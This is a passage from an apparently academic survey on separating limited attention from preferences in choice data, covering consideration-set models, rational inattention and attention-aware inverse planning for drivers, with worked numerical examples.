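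With all four in stock, she sees y and z and buys z. When y sells out, she sees x in its place and buys x. When z sells out too, she sees t in its place and buys t. Her first switch reveals that she prefers z to y, and her second that she prefers x to z. She therefore prefers x to y, even though she never buys x while y is in stock and buys y when only those two are on sale.

The ranking often stays incomplete. Suppose someone chooses x from a menu of x, y and z, but in pairs chooses x over y, y over z and z over x. She may like z best but overlook it whenever y is present, or like x best but overlook it when z is the only alternative. The observer can conclude only that she prefers x to y, because removing y from the full menu changes her choice from x to z.

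If a person's choices are perfectly consistent, removing an unchosen option never changes them, and the method reveals no preferences. The observer can't tell whether she compares everything or notices only what she buys. Dean (2022) names this as the approach's main weakness in the lecture slides *Bounded Rationality I*. The method also assumes that removing an overlooked option doesn't change what else a person notices, which can fail. On a crowded shelf, removing a product that a customer had overlooked might make its neighbour easier to see. The observer can detect some failures, because the model is wrong if the preferences it reveals form a cycle.

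### Options noticed independently

The same person often makes different choices from the same menu. *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2014) explains this variation by attention alone. In its model, a person has a fixed ranking of the options and notices each one independently, with a probability that is specific to that option and doesn't depend on what else is on the menu. She chooses the best option she notices, or a default such as buying nothing if she notices none.

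Suppose a worker passing a canteen counter takes an apple on 50% of days, a banana on 40% and nothing on 10%. If she prefers apples, she takes one whenever she notices them, so she must notice them with probability 0.5. She takes a banana when she notices the bananas but not the apples, which happens on 40% of days if she notices the bananas with probability 0.8. If she prefers bananas instead, she must notice them with probability 0.4 and the apples with probability 0.833, because 0.6 × 0.833 = 0.5.

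Taking the apples away distinguishes these two explanations. If she prefers apples, her banana share rises to 80%, because she now takes a banana every day she notices the bananas. If she prefers bananas, she was already doing this, so the share stays at 40%. Under this model, removing an option raises the shares only of options the person likes less.

The table adds a third explanation, a softmax chooser who notices everything and likes apples slightly better than bananas.

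| Explanation | Bananas after removing apples | Apples after removing bananas |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers apples, sometimes overlooks them | 80% | 50% |
| Prefers bananas, sometimes overlooks them | 40% | 83% |
| Softmax choice with full attention | 80% | 83% |

Removing the apples can't distinguish the softmax chooser from someone who prefers apples but often overlooks them, so the observer must also bring the apples back and remove the bananas. In Manzini and Mariotti's model, only one of these removals can change how often the other fruit is chosen, while under softmax choice both do. Dean sets out this test and a second one, which requires that removing an option change another option's share by the same proportion on every menu. Choices that pass both tests fit the model and determine the preference ranking and the probability of noticing each option.

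The data also have to show when people take the default. Horan (2018) points out in *Random consideration and choice* that it may be hard to observe when someone chooses nothing. If the canteen's till records only purchases, bananas make up 100% of them once the apples are gone, whichever explanation is right.

The independence assumption is strong too, since noticing one product often brings another to mind. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (Li, Tang and Zhang, 2026) adds such links to Manzini and Mariotti's model. Its example is Xiaomi's SU7 car, whose resemblance to the Porsche Taycan may have led buyers to think of the Porsche. If a shop removes a product completely, it also removes the reminder of other products, which confuses the comparison.

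Li and colleagues therefore also use products that are sold out but still on display. Such a product can still bring other products to mind, though nobody can buy it. Restocking it can take sales only from products the person likes less, so the change in sales reveals her ranking. With enough combinations of available and sold-out products, the choices identify the ranking, the links and the probabilities of noticing.

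### A weaker assumption about random attention

Cattaneo, Ma and colleagues (2017), in *A Random Attention Model*, assume only that removing an option never makes a consideration set without that option less likely. They leave open how a person comes to notice options. They call this assumption monotonic attention, and both attention filters and independent noticing satisfy it.

Under this assumption, a person prefers a to b if removing b makes her choose a less often. She chooses a when it is the best option in her consideration set. Removing b can't make the sets without b less likely, so if she then chooses a less often, she must sometimes have chosen a from a set that contained b.

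Cattaneo and colleagues show why the weaker assumption can be safer. Their online shopper likes c best, then a, then b. She uses two search engines and several devices, which list the products in different orders and show different numbers of them. Her choices are as follows:

| Products available | Chooses a | Chooses b | Chooses c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b and c | 50% | 15% | 35% |
| a and b | 85% | 15% | – |
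| a and c | 15% | – | 85% |
| b and c | – | 30% | 70% |

The popular logit attention model, which gives every possible consideration set a fixed weight, fits these figures perfectly. It implies that she ranks a first, b second and c last, although c is her favourite. Monotonic attention recovers only part of her ranking, but that part is correct. Removing b lowers the share of a from 50% to 15%, so she prefers a to b. No other removal lowers any share, so the position of c remains unknown.

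Because monotonic attention is a weak assumption, an observer who relies on it alone can't infer any preferences from many data sets. For a softmax chooser with full attention, removing an option raises the share of every other option, so every ranking remains possible. The same is true in the canteen example, where no removal lowers another fruit's share. There, the observer could infer a preference for apples only by assuming that the worker notices each fruit independently.

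*A Random Attention and Utility Model* (2021) relaxes the fixed ranking by letting preferences vary as well as attention. It also allows what people notice to depend on what they like.

All these methods also assume that the menu changes for reasons unrelated to preferences. Wang (2026), in *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus*, uses a food-delivery platform to show what can happen when this assumption fails. Half the platform's users prefer an established sushi restaurant and half prefer a pizzeria. The platform adds an expensive sushi restaurant that nobody orders from, and shows it to 90% of the sushi lovers but only 10% of the pizza lovers. The established sushi restaurant then gets 90% of the orders placed by users who see the newcomer, and 10% of the orders placed by users who do not.

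Even if every user notices everything and orders their favourite, an analyst might conclude that the newcomer draws attention to its rival. Wang proves that fully attentive people with varied tastes could produce any choice data if the menus they see depend on their tastes. Records of how often each menu appears can reduce this problem. In this example, the analyst can use them to work out that the established sushi restaurant would get exactly 50% of orders if nobody saw the newcomer, and between 45% and 50% if everybody did.

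### Advertisements and product attributes

Sometimes the observer knows what a shop or website has shown people, but not whether they noticed it. Cheung and colleagues model this case by assuming that an advertised set of products enters a person's consideration set with some probability, which they call permeation. The advertised products may then replace those she would have considered anyway, or be added to them.

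If the model doesn't restrict her own attention, the data can't rule out that the advertisements had no effect, because the attention-only explanation always fits. The data can still limit how large the effect was. If every advertisement includes her favourite product and she buys it only 10% of the time, the advertisements draw her attention at most 10% of the time.

Monotonic attention can also give a lower limit on the permeation probability. Suppose the shop advertises y alone on half of her visits while a better product, x, is in stock, and on a tenth of them after x sells out. Her purchases of y fall from 30% of visits to 20%. Her own attention cannot explain the fall, since removing a better product should never reduce purchases of y. If an advertisement that gets through displaces everything else she would have considered, the permeation probability must be at least (30 − 20)/(50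 − 10), or 25%.

Cheung and colleagues used 66,000 simulated data sets, each with five products, to test how well preferences can be inferred from choices under this version of the model. On average, the choices identified between five and seven of the ten pairwise preferences, and the number was higher when advertisements reached the consumer more often. Because the data came from the model itself and the calculations used exact choice probabilities, these results show how much could be inferred if the model were true and the observer had unlimited data on the menus in each data set.

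A person may also notice a product but overlook some of its attributes. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik, 2026) compares two rules for combining attributes. For example, a shopper might choose among three phones, one with the best screen size, another with the best camera quality and a third that is worst on both. The shopper attends to screen size with probability 0.6 and to camera quality with probability 0.9.

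Under a multiplicative rule, where a phone gains only by ranking first on an attribute, she buys the phone with the best screen 3% of the time, the one with the best camera 18% and the worst phone 1%. She buys nothing 78% of the time. Under an additive rule, where every rank counts, she buys the same three phones 30%, 32.5% and 12.5% of the time, and nothing 25% of the time. Her attention and her rankings are the same in both cases, so an observer who assumed the wrong rule could badly misjudge them.

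Under either rule, showing her one attribute at a time identifies both her preferences and her attention. Her choices between two phones reveal how she ranks them on that attribute, and how often she accepts a single phone reveals how often she attends to it. Basu Mallik and colleagues suggest that online retailers already have such data, because shoppers filter products by attribute. But shoppers choose their own filters, so Wang's objection applies here too.

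### Varying prices instead of menus

Outside laboratories, researchers rarely see the same people choose from every combination of products, but they often see prices change. *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?* (Abaluck and Adams, 2017) uses price changes to separate attention from preferences. In the paper's simplest case, a customer has an insurance plan that renews by default, and she considers a rival plan only if her own becomes expensive enough.

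If customers always compare both plans and their income doesn't affect the choice, only the difference in price matters. A £1 rise in the price of their current plan should then move as many customers to the rival as a £1 rise in the rival's price moves away from it. If customers are sometimes inattentive, a rise in the price of their current plan has an extra effect, because it prompts some of them to compare plans.

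Let μ be the probability that a customer considers the rival, s₁ the rival's market share and s₀ the default's share. With x₀ and x₁ as the prices of the default and the rival, Abaluck and Adams derive

∂ log μ/∂x₀ = (∂s₁/∂x₀ − ∂s₀/∂x₁)/s₁

Suppose the rival has 20% of the market. A £1 rise in the default's price adds 1.4 percentage points to the rival's share, while a £1 rise in the rival's price adds 1 point to the default's. Dividing the 0.4-point difference by the rival's 20% share gives the effect on attention, a rise of about 2% for each extra pound on the default's price.

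This gives the change in attention but not its level. To find the level, the observer adds up the changes as the default's price rises to the point where everyone considers the rival. If attention kept rising by 2% a pound for £50 and was then complete, it must have started at e⁻¹, or 37%. More than half of the customers who consider the rival would then be choosing it, despite its 20% share. If some customers would not consider the rival at any price of the default, the method would overstate attention. If attention did not respond to price at all, the two price effects would be equal and the observer would wrongly conclude that everyone was fully attentive.

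Abaluck and Adams tested a version for many products in a laboratory experiment. Participants chose repeatedly from subsets of ten goods, and the researchers fitted the model without data on which goods had been available. The model accurately recovered how often each good was available, and its preference estimates matched those made using the true menus. Conventional models made errors 2.5 times as large in predicting how one good's price affected demand for another. This is good evidence that the calculation works when its assumptions hold. But the experimenters' menus stood in for participants' attention, so the experiment does not show that attention in a shop follows the same pattern.

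Two applications used data from real markets. On the travel site Expedia, which had randomised the order of hotels in some search results, the estimates showed position affecting attention rather than preference, as one would expect. In Medicare Part D, a conventional model implied that people behaved as if switching plans cost them $1,000 to $1,400. Allowing for inattention reduced the estimate to between $0 and $300. Most people who stayed with a plan had apparently not looked at the alternatives.

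The method needs the price of the default to vary as well as the price of the alternative. A default of buying nothing has no price to vary, and *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (Patel, 2025) notes that Abaluck and Adams's theorems then require at least three options. Patel studies families choosing between a free state school and a private one. Suppose 40% choose the private school at a fee of £6,000. The other 60% may value it at less than £6,000, or every family may prefer it at that price while 60% never consider schools that expensive. Patel proves that, whenever income doesn't affect the choice, limits on the prices families consider can reproduce any pattern of choices that differences in taste could produce.

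Price changes also cannot separate attention from preferences if they leave the consideration set unchanged. Whatever the price, a customer will not buy a product they overlook, just as they will not buy one they would dislike at any price. *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* (2026) proves that a model with full attention and different preferences then yields exactly the same demand, although some conclusions about welfare still hold.

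Limited attention can also weaken buyers' response to prices even when they consider every product. Lu and Wang (2026), in *Bounded Attention and Attenuated Elasticities*, study markets where buyers underweight price differences. The data identify only the product of the attention weight and the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch between goods as relative prices change. An estimate of 2 could mean full attention and an elasticity of 2, or half attention and an elasticity of 4. As with the umbrella owner's pL, larger samples do not separate the two factors. Since the attention weight cannot exceed 1, the true elasticity here is at least 2.

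Some events make part of the population pay attention to a choice. *Identifying Inattention and Active Choice in Incomplete Social Assistance Takeup* (2025) gives the example of subscribers who have to decide whether to renew because their credit cards expire. Suppose 30% of these subscribers cancel in a month when 3% of the others do. If both groups value the service equally, about a tenth of the others were paying attention. The calculation would fail if the event also changed preferences, as moving house might change which electricity supplier suits a household.

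### Choices from a single menu

Even if neither menus nor prices vary, assuming a limit on how many options people overlook can rule out some preferences. Dean describes a 2021 result by Levon Barseghyan and colleagues, who let preferences differ between people and assume only that everyone considers some minimum number of options. With three options and a minimum of two, the option a person chooses can't be the one they like least, because they would have noticed something better. With five insurance plans and a minimum of four, the chosen plan must be one of the person's top two. This narrows the possible preferences without a model of attention, but the analyst has to justify the minimum.

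Knowing the pattern of attention would reveal more. If the person in the earlier example notices A only half the time, choosing it more than 25% of the time reveals that she prefers it, because she would choose it 25% of the time if she were indifferent. *Quantile Restrictions, Revealed Rankings, and the Limits of Multinomial Choice* (Komarova, 2026) studies when such thresholds exist. With two options, one threshold can be enough to reveal the ranking. With three or more, simple comparisons of choice shares reveal the ranking only if the attention probabilities are balanced in particular ways, and each extra option makes the conditions more restrictive. Without that balance, opposite rankings can produce the same shares.

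Komarova also cites a 2026 result by Allen on the limits of richer product data. If the observed characteristics that make options better or worse vary only within a bounded range, a model with limited attention can make the same predictions as one with full attention.

### Paying for information

The models so far treat attention as something that happens to a person. In theories of rational inattention, she decides how much to learn about her options, and weighs the benefit of a better choice against the cost of finding out. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay worked out in 2015 what this implies when the cost is λ times the amount of information, measured by the expected reduction in her uncertainty. In a situation where the options are worth v₁, v₂ and so on, she chooses option i with probability

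P(i) = P₀(i) exp(vᵢ/λ) / Σ P₀(j) exp(vⱼ/λ)

Here P₀(i) is how often she chooses option i across all situations. The formula is softmax choice, except that σ is now the cost of information rather than the noise, and options that she usually chooses get more weight.

Suppose a screen shows either mostly red or mostly blue dots, with equal probability, and a participant wins a prize for naming the more common colour. By symmetry, P₀ is one half for each answer, so she is right with probability exp(v/λ)/(1 + exp(v/λ)), where v is the value of the prize to her. If she is right 73% of the time, v/λ = 1, but v and the information cost λ could both be 1, or both be 10. Doubling the value of the prize would raise her accuracy to 88% in both cases, so offering larger prizes does not distinguish the two explanations.

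For one person, this is a choice of units, but it makes comparisons between two people ambiguous. If a second participant is right 88% of the time for the same prize, she may want it twice as much or need half as much effort to examine the dots. An observer who sets σ to the same value for both will attribute the whole difference to how much they want the prize.

The term P₀ can mislead an observer too. Suppose a woman chooses one café over another on 80% of days because it is usually better. On a day when the two are equally good, the formula still gives log-odds of log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, in favour of her usual café. An observer who saw only such days would conclude that she values that café more. Someone who knew how good each café was on every day could separate her habit from her response to quality.

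Caplin and Dean (2014) base their test in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* on data of this kind, which they call state-dependent stochastic choice data. The experimenter knows the true state on every trial, such as which colour is more common, and records how often the participant gives each answer in each state. The test does not require Matějka and McKay's formula for the cost of information.

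One requirement is that the participant uses what she learns sensibly. If most of the screens she calls red are blue, she would do better to answer blue on those trials. The other is that she directs her attention to where it earns her the most. Suppose she is right on 80% of trials with a £1 prize and 70% of trials with a £10 prize. Her expected winnings from one trial of each are £0.80 + £7, or £7.80. If she swapped the attention she gives the two tasks, she would expect to earn £0.70 + £8, or £8.70, for the same total effort, so no cost of information can make her original behaviour optimal.

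With the accuracies reversed, her behaviour is consistent with the theory and puts limits on the cost of attention. She raises her accuracy from 70% to 80% when the prize is £10 and the improvement is worth £1, but not when the prize is £1 and it is worth 10p. The extra attention therefore costs her between 10p and £1, and only prizes between £1 and £10 would narrow the range. Caplin and Dean show in general how far choices can reveal attention costs. In their experiments, participants in simple tasks adjusted their attention to the incentives as the theory predicts.

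These calculations recover attention by treating the value of the prizes as known, which is reasonable when an experimenter pays in cash. The tennis study similarly recovered beliefs by assuming that servers want to win. When we know neither the reward nor how hard it is to get information, a wrong answer may mean that the participant found the dots hard to examine or that she did not care much about the prize.

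## Estimating attentional biases in planning

The methods for menus deal with a person who overlooks whole options. In a task with many steps, someone may know all her options and still overlook an object that affects where they lead. A driver who has not noticed a patch of ice knows she can go straight on, but not that the car may slide if she does. To estimate such oversights from her driving, an observer needs a model of which objects she is likely to notice and how she plans given the ones she notices.

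### Value-guided construal

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, propose that people plan with a construal, a simplified version of the situation that contains only some of its objects. Given a construal c, a person works out the best plan π_c for a world that contains only those objects. She then carries out the plan in the real world, where the objects she left out can still get in her way. The value of representation of a construal is

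VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

Here U(π_c) is the utility of the plan in the real situation, and |c| is the number of objects in the construal, which stands for the mental effort of keeping track of them. Suppose each step through a maze lowers utility by 1, and overlooking a certain wall would add 5 steps to someone's route. Including the wall raises U(π_c) by 5 and |c| by only 1, so she should include it. Including a wall far from any sensible route saves her no steps, so she should leave it out.

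The model predicts that people choose among construals by the softmax rule. A maze with seven obstacles has 2⁷ = 128 possible construals. The chance that a person notices a given obstacle is the sum of the probabilities of the construals that contain it.

Someone who overlooks an obstacle in effect has a false belief about transition probabilities, because she thinks she can move through the space it occupies. As the gym example showed, a change in the reward can offset any such belief. Value-guided construal narrows the problem by allowing only 128 sets of beliefs in this maze and predicting how likely each one is.

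### What people notice in mazes

In Ho and colleagues' first experiment, 161 people moved a dot through 12 mazes and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They gave higher ratings to obstacles the model predicted they would include when planning. Because such ratings depend on introspection, other participants had to say which of two obstacles had been in the maze they had just completed. Some of these mazes contained obstacles that were far from the best route but important for choosing it. The model predicted both how accurately people remembered the obstacles and how confident they were.

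People might also remember an obstacle because they had looked at it or walked past it. Ho and colleagues therefore showed one control group the same patterns for the same length of time as the planners, but during an unrelated task. Another group followed a trail of crumbs along earlier participants' routes, so they made the same moves without planning them. The model still helped predict the planners' memories after the researchers accounted for both groups' memories.

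These experiments are good evidence that people notice what their plans require, but weaker evidence that they select construals according to the formula. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, point out that calculating the exact utility of a construal requires considering the full situation, which is more work than including every object from the start. Ho and colleagues do not present the calculation as the steps people take mentally.

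In Chen and colleagues' alternative model, a person imagines a route step by step, looking a little way ahead. She adds an obstacle to her construal only when the imagined route is about to run into it, and may forget it later. They compared this model with value-guided construal on Ho and colleagues' data. The two predicted participants' memory almost equally well, with correlations of 0.95 for the step-by-step model and 0.93 for value-guided construal. In two further experiments, participants had to move a mouse over hidden obstacles to reveal them. The step-by-step model did better in both, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.95 against 0.65 and 0.74 for value-guided construal. Hiding the obstacles may favour a step-by-step model, since participants cannot judge whether an obstacle is worth noticing before they find it.

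The difference matters when inferring attention from actions. Suppose two routes look equally good at first, but an obstacle blocks one of them further on. Under value-guided construal, a careful planner notices the obstacle and takes the open route. Under the step-by-step model, she may take the open route because she happened to imagine it first. In that case, an observer who saw only her route and assumed value-guided construal would wrongly conclude that she had noticed the obstacle.

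Attention also spreads between neighbouring objects. In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* (2025), da Silva Castanheira, Shea and Fleming reanalysed Ho and colleagues' awareness ratings and ran a new experiment with eye tracking. People who were more aware of an obstacle's nearest neighbours were also more aware of the obstacle itself, even after controlling for the predictions of value-guided construal. The effect was strong in some participants and almost absent in others. With any method of estimating a person's attentional biases, researchers could mistake this spillover for an interest in the neighbouring objects.

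### Adding biases to the model

Sounak Banerjee and colleagues, in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, add biases to value-guided construal and then estimate them from behaviour. Their driver starts in state s and chooses a construal C, which is a set of objects. Her policy π_C is the one that would be optimal if the road contained only those objects. The value of the construal is

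VOR(s,C) = V(s,π_C) − |C|

The term V(s,π_C), called the behavioural utility, is the reward she can expect when she follows that policy on the real road. A bias term H(s,C) then makes some construals likelier than their value alone would justify:

P(C|s) = exp(VOR(s,C) + H(s,C)) / Σ exp(VOR(s,D) + H(s,D))

The sum runs over all possible construals D. In the simplest version, H(s,C) adds a weight λ for each object of a given kind in the construal. Someone who learned to drive in North Dakota might have a positive weight for ice, while someone from southern California might have a negative one.

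Suppose that a driver loses 4 on average by driving over a patch of ice, because she may slip into a traffic cone, and loses 2 by steering round it. Noticing the ice therefore gains her 2, minus 1 for the attention this takes, so her log-odds of noticing it are 2 − 1 + λ, where λ is her attentional bias. She notices the ice on 73% of trips if she has no bias, and on 27% if λ = −2. If she steers round the ice whenever she notices it and drives over it otherwise, we can infer λ from the share of trips on which she drives over it.

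Usually, an observer can't tell which construal produced a trip, because several construals could have led to the same actions. The likelihood of a trip therefore adds up all the possibilities:

P(trip|λ) = Σ P(C|s₁) Π π_C(aₜ|sₜ)

For each construal, the observer multiplies together the probabilities of the actions the driver took, then multiplies the result by the probability that she chose that construal in the starting state s₁. The observer then sums these products over all construals. The estimate is the set of weights that makes all the observed trips together most probable.

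This formula assumes that the driver keeps one construal for the whole trip, so the driver cannot first notice the ice on reaching it. To capture finer differences in attention, Ho and colleagues also built a version of their model in which people revise their construal as they plan. But people do not revise freely. In *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning* (2023), Ho, Cohen and Griffiths studied 377 adults in one experiment and 294 in another. A model in which people avoid both detail and switching between representations explained their choices and reaction times. A fixed construal may therefore be a reasonable approximation for a short manoeuvre but not for a long drive.

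### Why high stakes hide a bias

Banerjee and colleagues first tested the method in a small grid world. The simulated driver earns 100 for reaching a goal and loses 10 for hitting a cone. Hitting a parked car loses 100 and ends the trip. Ice has no penalty itself, but a car on ice slips left or right with probability 0.4 and may hit something. In one scenario with two patches of ice, an unbiased driver who notices everything avoids both. A driver with a weight of −10 for ice drives over the first patch but not the second, and one with a weight of −100 drives over both and risks hitting parked cars.

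Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with random weights between −50 and 50 for ice, cones and parked cars. Each driver made five trips in each of 25 scenarios. The method recovered the weights for ice and cones well, but was much less accurate for parked cars. They explain that the value of noticing a parked car outweighs the bias.

In a variant of the ice example, a parked car stands directly in the driver's path. If she overlooks it, she loses 100 for the crash and the 100 she would have earned at the goal. She loses only 2 by steering round it and 1 by noticing it, so her log-odds of noticing it are 197 + λ. For any weight λ between −50 and 50, the log-odds are at least 147, so she will notice the car on every trip anyone could record, and drivers with weights of −50 and 50 will behave identically. A strong bias could still have an effect where the driver would hit a parked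 car only after slipping on ice, because the expected loss from overlooking the car is smaller there.

A bias is easiest to measure when the driver notices an object on some trips and misses it on others. If each trip reveals whether she noticed it, the information a trip provides about λ is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that she notices. This is 0.25 when p is one half, but only 0.0066 when her log-odds of noticing are 5, which means she notices the object 99.3% of the time. An observer would then need about 38 times as many trips to estimate λ equally precisely.

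The driver's actions also don't reveal a bias about objects that make no difference to her route, because she acts the same whether or not she notices them. Driving records are therefore most informative about objects of moderate importance. This is a problem for preventing accidents, since the rarest lapses can be the most dangerous.

### Can a different reward explain the same driving?

Standard inverse reinforcement learning would treat a driver who crosses ice as liking ice, or at least not minding it. Banerjee and colleagues looked for a case where this explanation fails. They simulated 100 trips by a driver with weights of −10 for ice, 10 for cones and 0 for parked cars. They gave an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm the true rewards and let it add a bonus or penalty for driving on ice, and another for ice between two cones. The algorithm could also adjust the softmax noise,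 the rate of purely random actions and the discount factor.

The best-fitting agent was noisier than the original driver and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The original driver crossed two patches between cones about equally often, whereas the fitted agent crossed the first and largely avoided the second. Attention-aware inverse planning fitted the trips much better, as expected, because the same model had generated them.

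The experiment shows that these added rewards were not enough, but it does not rule out every reward function. The reward log π(a|s) would still match how often the driver takes each action in each state, but it might not match the pattern of actions over a whole trip. Suppose a delivery driver reaches the same icy patch twice on each trip and fails to notice it on half of her trips. She crosses it both times on those trips and avoids it both times on the others. A softmax agent with a fixed reward could also cross the ice half the time, but it would choose independently each time it reached the patch, so it would cross exactly once on half of its trips.

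Records of complete trips can thus contain evidence that a table of action frequencies leaves out. They show that something stayed the same within each trip and changed between trips, but they don't show that it was attention. A driver who was in a hurry on half of her trips, and cared less about slipping on those trips, could produce the same records.

### Twelve minutes of simulated driving

To test the method on realistic roads, Banerjee and colleagues chose ten scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic. The scenes involved a lot of interaction between vehicles, with a driver having to give way, merge or change lanes. In a simulator, a trained driving program controlled one car while the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements.

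The researchers represented inattention by hiding all but one of the other vehicles from the program. In one motorway scene, the program drove almost as well when it could see only the vehicle it had to pass as when it could see everything. When it could see only a vehicle behind, it headed straight for its goal and crashed. Each construal, or simplified view of the scene, contained exactly one vehicle. All construals therefore required the same amount of attention, so that amount did not affect the choice between them, and the study concerns which vehicle a driver notices rather than how many.

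The biases depended on three features of the other vehicle: how far it lay from the driver's direction of travel, how much its heading differed from hers, and whether it was approaching. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 215 drivers with different weights for these features and recorded 80 nine-second trips for each, or 12 minutes of driving. The method recovered the weights reliably. In a separate test, the researchers varied the amount of driving from 1.5 to 75 minutes, and the errors levelled off at about 12 minutes.

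Twelve minutes is encouragingly little, but the figure comes from simulated drivers who differ only in three weights. The observer also knew their rewards and used the same driving program to calculate how well each construal would work. Real drivers differ in skill, caution and habits, and may notice vehicles for reasons that the three features do not capture. Observing more driving would not correct a wrong list of features. Banerjee and colleagues name tests on human behaviour as an important next step.

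### What the known reward contributes

Giving the observer the true reward function removes a further ambiguity. Banerjee and colleagues do not derive it, but it follows from their equations. Suppose that every reward doubles. The value of following any given policy on the real road then doubles too. If each construal still leads to the same policy, an observer can offset the change exactly by subtracting the original behavioural utility from the bias:

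H′(s,C) = H(s,C) − V(s,π_C)

The exponent in the softmax rule is unchanged, since 2V − |C| + H′ = V − |C| + H. The driver therefore chooses every construal with the same probability as before and makes the same trips. Doubling all rewards leaves the construed policies unchanged if she always takes the action that seems best to her. If she chooses actions by the softmax rule, the noise in those choices must also double for the policies to stay the same.

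In the ice example, the driver with λ = −2 gained 2 by noticing the ice, so her log-odds of noticing it were 2 − 1 − 2 = −1. If she cares twice as much about everything that happens on the road, she gains 4, and a bias of −4 gives the same log-odds. The same log-odds therefore fit both a driver who is mildly inattentive to a small danger and one who is very inattentive to a larger danger.

Which explanation is right affects how much help is worth to her. She fails to notice the ice on 73% of trips, so a system that steered round it on those trips would gain her an average of 1.46 a trip under the first explanation and 2.92 under the second. If the system also caused her annoyance equivalent to a loss of 2 a trip, she would be better off with it only under the second explanation.

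This exact trade-off requires a bias that can take any value for any construal. Banerjee and colleagues restrict the biases by giving every patch of ice the same weight. Suppose that noticing one patch gains the driver 2 and noticing another gains her 6, and let k be the unknown factor that multiplies all rewards. Her log-odds of noticing them are 2k − 1 + λ and 6k − 1 + λ. The difference is 4k, so an observer who sees how often she misses each patch can work out k and then λ.

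Like the exclusion restrictions used to estimate patience, this calculation relies on an independence assumption, in this case that the driver's bias does not depend on what is at stake. That is doubtful for a feature such as whether a vehicle is approaching, because approaching vehicles often matter most. The penalty for attending to an object is also an assumption. If an analyst set it at 2 per object instead of 1, every λ in the grid world would be 1 higher and the predictions would be the same.

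*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves a closely related result for people who compare two chatbot answers, as developers often ask them to do to collect data on human preferences. In Xing's model, the log-odds of choosing answer i over answer j are η + β(Rᵢ − Rⱼ), where β is the attention a person gives to the difference in quality and η is a default tendency, such as a liking for whichever answer comes first. If η can vary freely between pairs, any rewards fit any choice probabilities. Even with no default tendencies, if β can vary freely between pairs, any rewards that rank each pair as the majority does fit the choice probabilities. A nearly even split may therefore mean that the answers are about equally good, or that the difference is hard to spot.

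Ignoring attention can reverse a ranking. Suppose A is the best answer, B the next best and C the worst. People choose A over B 60% of the time and A over C 60% of the time, but B over C 88% of the time, because C's faults are obvious beside B. The majority chooses the better answer in every pair, but when Xing fits the usual model, which gives each answer one score and assumes equal attention to every pair, B ranks above A. This happens because the model has to compromise between the three comparisons, and B's large win over C raises B's score.

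Xing also examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. The votes contained cycles (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A) too large to be sampling noise. No single set of scores can reproduce such cycles. Uneven attention would cause them, but so could differences in taste between voters, so we cannot tell from the votes how much of the pattern is due to attention.

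### Inferring the reward and the construal together

When the reward is unknown, an observer can try to infer it together with the construal. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky et al., 2023) gives the example of Alice, who wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only by going through a building, which is unlocked. If she doesn't realise that the building is unlocked, she will go to the restaurant, and an observer who assumes she knows will conclude that she prefers the restaurant.

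Rane and colleagues' observer applies Bayes' rule to pairs of explanations:

P(R,T̃|trip) ∝ P(trip|R,T̃) P(R,T̃)

Here R is the reward function and T̃ gives the transition probabilities the person plans with, which depend on her construal. The researchers tested this in three grids with a pink goal, a yellow goal and blocks that act as buildings. Some blocks have light-blue notches a person can walk through if she notices them. In one grid she can reach both goals without using notches, but in the other two the pink goal is enclosed.

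| Explanation | Goal in the open grid | Goal in the two enclosed grids |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers pink, notices notches | Pink | Pink |
| Prefers pink, overlooks notches | Pink | Yellow |
| Prefers yellow, notices notches | Yellow | Yellow |
| Prefers yellow, overlooks notches | Yellow | Yellow |

When a simulated person went to the pink goal once and the yellow goal twice, the joint method correctly inferred that she preferred pink and overlooked the notches. A method that inferred only the reward assigned a high probability to her preferring yellow. The open grid was needed to separate these explanations, because an observer who saw only the enclosed grids could not tell whether someone who walked round the blocks preferred yellow or had failed to notice a way to the pink goal. As with the gym-goers, a second environment separates the explanations only if something stays the same in both,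 which here includes her failure to notice the notches.

Rane and colleagues also asked 100 people to interpret these routes. In the difficult case, 70% correctly said that the person preferred pink, compared with 98% or 99% who answered correctly in the other three. Their answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint method's and 0.76 with the reward-only method's, but each correlation is based on only four cases. Participants read in the instructions that people always choose their preferred goal if they think they can reach it, and that some might not be paying attention to the notches. The experiment therefore shows that people can reason about someone else's construal when they know what she might have overlooked, but it doesn't test whether they, or an algorithm, could work out the possible oversights for themselves.

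The result also depends on the prior probabilities P(R,T̃). Under value-guided construal, the reward and the construal are connected, because someone who cares more about the pink goal has more reason to look for a way in. Suppose noticing the notches takes effort equivalent to 1 unit of reward and lets her reach the pink goal, which she values D units more than the yellow one. Her log-odds of noticing them are D − 1. She overlooks them 12% of the time if D is 3 and 62% of the time, about five times as often, if D is 0.5, so overlooking them is evidence that her preference for pink is mild. An observer who treated attention and reward as independent would miss this evidence, but assuming the connection would lead an observer to underestimate the preferences of someone who never notices notches, whatever she prefers.

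## Interventions and measurements beyond passive observation

The methods described so far work mainly from records of what people chose and rely on assumptions to decide between explanations. Some researchers prefer to collect different data. They can change a person's situation, such as by removing an option from a menu or raising a payoff by a known amount, and observe the response. They can also measure attention or beliefs more directly, by tracking people's eyes or asking them questions.

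### Two users who act alike

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Lucas Biechy and colleagues study an AI assistant that watches a user choose repeatedly among several options. Option k succeeds with a fixed probability μ_k, which the user doesn't know. She wants as many successes as possible. The assistant sees which options she picks but not whether they succeed.

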